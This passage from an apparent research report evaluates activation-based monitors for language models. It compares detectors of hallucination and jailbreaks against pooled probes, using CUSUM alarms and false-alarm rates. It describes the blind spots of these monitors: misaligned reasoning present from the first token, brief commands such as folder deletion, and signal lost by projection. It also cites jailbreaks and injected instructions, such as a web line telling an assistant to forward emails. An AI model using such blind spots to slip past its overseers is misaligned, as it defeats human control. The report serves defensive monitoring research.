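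Wilson and Akrout's detector probably isn't checking facts, because whether a summary is faithful depends on the article, which their method does not take as input. According to *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), 87% of HaluEval's hallucinations are subtle rewordings or plausible inferences that introduce an error. A summary with one altered detail may not look false on its own.

Detectors that read the article do no better than the 0.999 reached without it by Wilson and Akrout's detector, as one would expect if that detector recognizes authorship. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) fine-tuned a text classifier to compare HaluEval's summaries with their sources, and it reached an AUROC of 0.988. Its F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73 when they withheld the sources, but they didn't retrain it for that test, so a classifier built for summaries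 alone might do much better. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) compared summaries with articles using small off-the-shelf models, which scored between 0.47 and 0.68.

Researchers have found similar shortcuts in HaluEval's question-answering part. Correct answers there are mostly short names, while false ones are long sentences, so word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.970, according to *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026). In *PARALLAX* (2026), a baseline that uses only a text embedding reaches 0.98 on this part, and between 0.69 and 0.89 on three other benchmarks that also supply ready-made correct and false answers. Neither HaluEval figure covers the summaries, so the size of any length effect there is unknown.

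Length can also distort detectors on freely generated answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length alone gave an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral on three sets of questions. EigenScore, a detector based on the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix of internal vectors, scored 0.75 and 0.69, and its correlation with length was 0.83 and 0.89. The differential residual score sums errors across tokens, so it grows with length and also needs to be checked against it. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens would remove the direct effect of length.

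The authorship problem is less likely to affect the other datasets. A language model wrote all the biographies in WikiBio, and a single model wrote the responses in each of Aegis and BeaverTails. The results on these datasets are also much more modest, as one would expect if authorship explained the HaluEval result. But the difference could also arise because WikiBio and FELM provide less data for fitting and involve judging single sentences. Topic could still be a shortcut in all of these datasets. For instance, if mathematical sentences in FELM are wrong more often than sentences about writing, recognising mathematics would help detect errors.

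A researcher could remove most of these shortcuts from HaluEval by having the same language model write both the correct and the false summaries, having people check the labels, and matching the two classes by length. *FlashAttention with Statistics* does this matching for HaluEval's answers by keeping equal numbers of correct and false ones at every word count, which left only 1,108 of 10,000. *PARALLAX* suggests discounting any detector whose AUROC isn't at least 0.05 above that of the text-only baseline. No detector could meet that standard on HaluEval's existing question-answering data, because the baseline's AUROC there is already 0.98.

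## Which failures could such a monitor catch, and would it beat a simpler one?

The classifiers in the previous section score a finished response. A live monitor has to decide at every token whether to interrupt, so it needs an alarm rule, and its mistakes accumulate over a long response. Researchers have built several detectors that follow activations while a language model reads or writes, and at least one clearly beats a probe that uses only the last token. But nobody has shown that a fitted linear model of the activations beats a probe that pools over tokens. Pooled probes take little compute and are already in use.

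### From prediction errors to alarms

The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single innovation $e_t$ is unusually large. Its size is usually measured by $e_t^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}e_t$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the innovations on ordinary text. For normally distributed innovations in 128 dimensions, this quantity has a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 16, and it exceeds about 196 once in 10,000 tokens. With the alarm threshold set at 196, a disturbance along one direction must be about 8.3 standard deviations in size to trigger the alarm half the time. If the developer knew which direction to monitor, 3.7 would be enough for the same false-alarm rate. Monitoring every direction therefore makes the rule much less sensitive, but the developer doesn't need to know in advance which direction a failure will affect.

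A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) detects small, lasting changes faster than a threshold on single tokens. It works like the change-point score described earlier, but at each token it adds $z_t - k$ instead of the log-probability ratio. Here $z_t$ is any standardised score, such as the size of the innovation, and $k$ is a small allowance that pulls the sum back to zero on ordinary text. If the score rises permanently by one standard deviation and we accept one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, a single-token threshold takes about 300 tokens on average to react, while CUSUM takes fewer than 20.

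With a switching model, the natural rule is to raise an alarm when the model assigns high probability to a regime that earlier data linked to bad text. The least promising rule is to refit the transition matrix over a sliding window and raise an alarm when its eigenvalues move. The window would have to be long, so the alarm would come late, and spurious eigenvalues could move without any real change in the activations.

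### False alarms add up

One false alarm per 10,000 tokens sounds strict. But a response of 2,000 tokens gives the monitor 2,000 chances to be wrong. If the false alarms are independent, the share of harmless responses with at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{2000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.2} \approx 18\%.$$

To flag only 1% of harmless responses, the monitor can raise at most one false alarm per 199,000 tokens. If scores follow a bell curve, the threshold must rise from 3.7 to 4.4 standard deviations. Real scores probably include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so the threshold would have to be even higher.

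Unsafe responses are also rare. Suppose one response in a thousand is unsafe and the monitor catches 90% of them. About one alarm in 200 is genuine if the monitor also flags 18% of harmless responses, and about one in 12 if it flags only 1% of them.

Assuming that tokens trigger false alarms independently is pessimistic, because neighbouring tokens tend to trigger alarms together. If false alarms came in runs of ten, a monitor with the same false-alarm rate per token would flag only about 2% of the responses. A developer should measure false alarms per response on real traffic rather than calculate them from a rate per token.

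### How quickly can an alarm come?

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applies the classical theory of this problem to language models. Suppose each token after a change supplies $D$ nats of evidence on average, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the monitor's readings after the change and before it. If the monitor may raise one false alarm per $\gamma$ tokens, then for large $\gamma$ no rule can have an average delay much below

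$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}.$$

Itkin tested this on RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which people marked every hallucinated passage. The test set has 2,700 responses, and 943 of them contain a hallucination. The detectors read 33 numbers per token, such as text statistics and log-probabilities, but no activations. Itkin estimates $D$ at 3.5 nats, which gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens at one false alarm per 100 tokens. The real detectors were far slower:

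| Detector | Average delay when it catches the onset (tokens) | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on each token | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier on each token | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |
| The same, trained on shuffled tokens | 15.6 | 21% |

The recurrent network has the shortest average delay, but that average covers only the onsets it catches, and it catches fewer than either per-token classifier. When Itkin counts each miss as a delay of all the tokens left in the response, the average delay is 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes about two thirds of the recurrent network's advantage over the linear classifier to a better score for each token, and less than a quarter to adding up evidence over time.

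These results allow one false alarm per 100 tokens, which is very lenient. Responses average about 120 tokens, so the detectors would flag about 70% of clean responses if the false alarms were independent. Even so, they miss most hallucination onsets. The average hallucinated passage is 11 tokens long, so an alarm after 11.5 tokens usually comes after the passage has ended.

Another of Itkin's detectors is the closest to a fitted linear model. It assumes that the readings follow one bell curve before the change and a different one after it, and it feeds the resulting evidence into CUSUM. Its delay was about 41 tokens, the longest of any detector, and adding more readings made it worse. A linear model with Gaussian noise relies on a similar assumption, although it would account for correlations between neighbouring tokens, which Itkin's version ignores. The result is still a reason to learn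 the alarm score from labelled data instead of deriving it from a bell curve.

### Failures with a recognisable signature

No published experiment has tested a linear model of token-by-token activations on any of the failures below, so each failure is graded on whether *any* monitor has detected it from changes over the course of a text.

| Failure | What a fitted model should show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
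| Repetition loop | Unusually small errors | Only argued |
| Sudden change after injected text | A jump in the errors | Shown for one kind of attack |
| Gradual drift over many turns | Small errors that keep pointing the same way | Suggestive |
| Onset of fabrication | Errors of a different typical size | Shown, but most onsets go undetected |
| Reasoning that goes astray | Erratic errors | Suggestive |

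**Repetition loops.** If a model keeps repeating the same eight tokens, its activations nearly repeat every eight steps. A matrix fitted to the loop would have eight eigenvalues of size 1, spaced evenly around a circle. A matrix that also receives the past vectors should predict the loop very well, so an alarm triggered only by large errors would miss it. A few lines of code can check whether the last twenty tokens have already appeared, so there is little reason to use activations here.

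**Injected text.** The best evidence concerns adversarial suffixes, strings that an attacker adds to a forbidden request and optimises by computer until the model complies. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, apply CUSUM to the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how uncertain the model is. They standardise this entropy against its typical value in the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions at the start. They estimate that the suffix begins one token after the sum was last zero.

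The evaluation used 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is overall. On Llama-2-7B, a sequential test on one number had an AUROC of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.82, compared with an F1 of 0.74 for the best detector based on perplexity in short windows and 0.67 for flagging everything. About 80% of its alarms fell inside the attack suffix, against 17% to 46% for the perplexity detectors, so it can locate an attack as well as detect it.

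Their main setting has no allowance ($k=0$), which could cause false alarms on long prompts because the sum tends to grow even on ordinary text. If the scores are independent with variance 1, the sum averages about 8 after 100 tokens and 25 after 1,000, so a long enough harmless prompt will cross any threshold. The result also may not extend to instructions in plain English, such as a line in a web page telling an AI assistant to forward the user's emails. Such a line need not make the model uncertain. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) computes entropy at middle layers instead, and argues that averaging over a whole prompt can hide the few tokens that matter.

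CUSUM is designed to detect gradual drift, but it needs a lot of text. If drift has moved the score by a tenth of a standard deviation, each independent token supplies 0.005 nats of evidence. At one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, detection takes about 1,800 tokens, and longer if neighbouring errors are correlated. Carson and Reisizadeh's false-belief experiment suggests that activations do reflect such drift, at least at the level of sentences. However, every long conversation drifts in some way. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares its probes with a baseline that uses only the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns, and a drift monitor should have to beat the same baseline.

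**Onset of fabrication.** Itkin found that hallucinated and faithful tokens differ more in how widely their readings spread than in their averages, which is mildly encouraging for a monitor based on the size of prediction errors. A detector that used the spread caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets of fabrication than the best per-token score, though only for language models with public weights.

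**Reasoning errors.** *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) studies seven models that reason in writing before they answer. The researchers train a probe to predict whether the answer will be wrong, read its score at every token, and describe the resulting curve by features such as trend and volatility. On types of mathematics problem it had not seen, a second classifier using these features beat the probe alone in 38 of 49 cases, by 6.3 points of AUROC on average. Volatility was among the most useful features.

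However, the prediction was nearly as good after 5% of the reasoning as after all of it. A classifier that detects the step where the reasoning fails should improve a lot as more steps become available, so this one may instead be detecting that the problem is hard. For five of the seven models, the curve's features also gave no gain when the researchers trained on one mathematics dataset and tested on another.

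### What the monitor would miss

A test for change compares activations with an earlier normal stretch, so it can miss a model that behaves badly from the first token. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) studies a small model that reasons in vectors instead of words, and finds that the signal of misaligned reasoning is concentrated in the earliest positions. Comparing the activations with a linear model fitted to ordinary text helps only partly. If bad intent shows up as a constant offset along a slow pattern, the Kalman filter makes a few large prediction errors, then includes the offset in its estimate of the hidden state and predicts well again. The monitor should therefore check the estimated state as well as the errors, which means reading a property off the current activations, as a probe does.

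The monitor can also miss brief events. Itkin measured a rate of 0.78 nats per token for the recurrent network's score. At that rate, a CUSUM that allows one false alarm per 10,000 tokens needs about 12 tokens of evidence, and a command that deletes a folder can be shorter than that. Lowering the threshold would catch more such commands but also cause more false alarms.

Projecting activations onto fewer dimensions can also remove the signal a monitor needs. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model complies. Doda calculated the average direction in which jailbreaks missed by a probe differ from harmless prompts. The 64 directions with the most variance contained only 11.5% of its squared length in Llama 3.1 8B, 29% in Mistral 7B and 34% in OLMo 3 7B. A linear dynamical system fitted in those 64 dimensions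 would discard most of the difference, though it would keep more than Doda's probe, whose own 64 directions contained 2% to 4%.

### Safety has no subspace of its own

Choosing better dimensions would solve this if a small set of directions held the safety-relevant information and little else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025) looked for such a set in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find one.

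Most of their experiments concern weights. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and found the main directions of the difference. Then they trained the model further, on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update along those directions. These directions accounted for about the same share of each update's size. Keeping that part made both kinds of training more effective than keeping an equally large random part. When they trained on a mix of 20% harmful data and 80% mathematics, removing the directions from the update reduced harmfulness and mathematical ability together. Harmful and helpful prompts also produced activations in overlapping regions.

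So picking the right subspace isn't enough to make a fit in 40 or 128 dimensions specific to safety. Its prediction errors will also vary with topic, style and difficulty.

Despite this finding, activations may still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose harmful prompts have vectors near $(1, 0)$ and harmless ones near $(-1, 0)$. Both groups span the same line, so their subspaces overlap completely, but the sign of the first number separates them. A probe uses this kind of difference in position, which a monitor would miss if it only checked whether a vector lies in the usual subspace.

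### Unusual but harmless text

Typos, like rare names and changes of language, could set off false alarms. *Latent Undertow* (2026) finds that a typo sharply rotates the activations at the mistyped token, and that the effect fades quickly over the following tokens. The monitor's one-step prediction error would therefore tend to peak at typos.

Typos also hurt probes, but pooling across positions largely fixes the problem. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an accumulation of common typing errors lowered the detection rate of a probe that reads a single position by 12 percentage points. Probes that combine many positions lost at most half a point when the errors were in one place, and about 3.8 points when they were spread out. A linear monitor could smooth its prediction errors in the same way, but it would then react more slowly.

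Code, poetry and tables should cause similar problems. Fitting the linear model to more varied text would help, but it would also raise the typical error, which would hide smaller disturbances.

### Probes and polynomial classifiers

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum to a probability. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend this with powers of weighted sums. They average the activation vectors over the prompt to get $\bar h$ and compute

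$$s = w_0 + w_1^{\top}\bar h + \sum_{k=2}^{5}\sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_{kr}\,(u_{kr}^{\top}\bar h)^k.$$

The first two terms of the polynomial are an ordinary linear probe. The higher powers let the classifier respond to combinations of activations, as the appended products do in extended DMD. Training adds one power at a time and leaves the earlier terms fixed, so the sum up to any power works as a classifier. A monitor can therefore classify clear cases with the linear part and compute the rest only for uncertain ones. Oldfield and colleagues call this *dynamic* monitoring because the amount of computation varies. The classifier does not track how activations change from token to token, because it averages them and so loses their order.

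They trained their classifiers on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to deceive a filter. The activations came from one layer of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model:

| Monitor | F1 on test prompts | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 86.9 | 5,377 |
| Polynomial classifier | 88.5 | 1.4 million |
| GPT-4o mini with instructions | 86.6 | not public |
| Llama Guard 3 | 76.9 | 8 billion |

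The guard model and GPT-4o mini were not trained on this dataset, which puts them at a disadvantage. Still, a probe with about 5,000 parameters did as well as a separate language model. The polynomial beat the linear probe by only 0.04 to 1.4 points at the best layer of each of four language models.

Both kinds of probe do worse on new data. On Gemma, the linear probe's F1 fell from about 98 on held-out training prompts to 88 on WildGuardMix's own test set. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, only 33% of the prompts flagged by the linear probe were toxic, compared with 44% for the polynomial probe. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, both probes flagged about a third of the acceptable texts. Oldfield and colleagues attribute much of this to differences in what the datasets count as harmful, and some of the texts labeled acceptable are indeed sexually explicit.

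Laboratories have developed pooled probes further. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing designs failed when moved from short inputs to long ones. New designs handled the longer inputs, but performing well on other kinds of new data also required more diverse training examples. Pairing probes with a language model prompted to classify the text gave the best accuracy for the money. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini. For AI agents, which act over many steps, *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) finds that linear probes identify risk more reliably than the outputs of guard models.

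The difference in compute between a linear probe and a fitted linear model is too small to matter when choosing between them. On Gemma, projecting to 128 dimensions and applying a matrix takes about 130 times as many multiplications as a linear probe, but that is still less than 0.003% of what the language model needs. The linear model's advantage is that it needs no examples of bad behaviour. This helps little with harmful requests, because large labelled collections of them exist, but it would matter more for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded yet.

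### Detectors that follow the activations

Sundarakrishna and Maheshwari (2026) built the detector closest to this report's subject, using a Koopman autoencoder. They fit a Koopman matrix in the autoencoder's coordinates and calculate a risk score from the imaginary parts of the matrix's eigenvalues, on the theory that jailbreaks make the model's internal state oscillate. Their abstract gives no accuracy figures and no comparison with a probe.

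The theory behind the score is doubtful because even random matrices have mostly complex eigenvalues, and a pattern with complex eigenvalues can die away before it completes a cycle. To be convincing, the score would have to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts of the same length and style.

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a complete system that monitors a model as it writes. At each of eight layers, the system fits one bell curve to the activations for harmless instructions and another to those for malicious ones, then scores each token by which curve its activations are closer to. It averages the scores over the last eight tokens and over the layers, then smooths the result. If the smoothed score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a language model judges the text so far.

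With the monitor, the attack success rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell to between 2% and 10%, depending on the model. It was 7% to 9% with Qwen3Guard, the best overall of the alternatives, which checked only the prompts. The monitor raised the alarm after 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks, and after 86 for the slowest to be detected.

Without the judge, false positives rose by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the full system. Running the judge every 40 tokens with no activation monitor gave the same 1-point rise but added 750 milliseconds per response instead of 190, so in that comparison the activations only save time. Liu and colleagues don't compare their score with a trained probe. The score uses token order only through smoothing, because it doesn't predict each vector from the previous one.

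Doda does compare with a probe on the same data. The probe reads only the last token of the prompt. The alternative projects every token's activations to 64 dimensions and fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless prompts. Each has two regimes that generate vectors around a fixed average. The score is the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, divided by the number of tokens. Neither method saw any jailbreaks in training, and the harmless test prompts were ones that merely sound dangerous:

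| Model | Jailbreaks caught (probe) | Jailbreaks caught (Markov) | Harmless prompts flagged (probe) | Harmless prompts flagged (Markov) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The improvement is large, and looking at more tokens is not enough to explain it. Taking the probe's highest score over all positions flagged every jailbreak but also every harmless prompt.

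Yet the experiment doesn't show that the sequence matters. Within a regime, the Markov models have no matrix that links one vector to the next, so they are switching models with offsets only. Doda doesn't test a probe on the average activation or a single Gaussian per class in the same 64 dimensions, and either might perform as well. Doda also doesn't test harmless requests in the same jailbreak templates, so the models might be reacting to the long role-play text around a request rather than to the request itself. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic rather than a monitor to deploy.

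Chrabąszcz and colleagues come closest to the right comparison because their baseline is a pooled probe. Across models and training sets, the average AUROC of a probe for harmful answers was 92.5 when it pooled activations by their maximum, 91.3 when it averaged them, and 72.0 when it read only the last token. Single-token scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so they would be a poor basis for an alarm.

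Adding features of the score's path over time helped most where the pooled probe was weak. In the 34 of 112 combinations of training and test data where the pooled probe's AUROC was below 70, the gain averaged 21.7 points. On test data like the training data, the gain was only 0.5 to 2 points for the five Llama and Qwen models. It was 11 and 14 points for the two Gemma models, but their pooled probes used the maximum score, and switching to the average would have gained about 9 points in each case without any path features.

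When all the training data came from WildGuardMix and the test data from Aegis, the same five Llama and Qwen models gained 4.7 points on average, though one got slightly worse. This is the best sign so far that following a signal through a text can help when the test data differs from the training data. However, the signal is the score of a probe, which needs labelled examples, rather than the error of a fitted linear model. For harmful answers, the most useful features also mainly described where the score settled at the end of the reasoning rather than how it got there.
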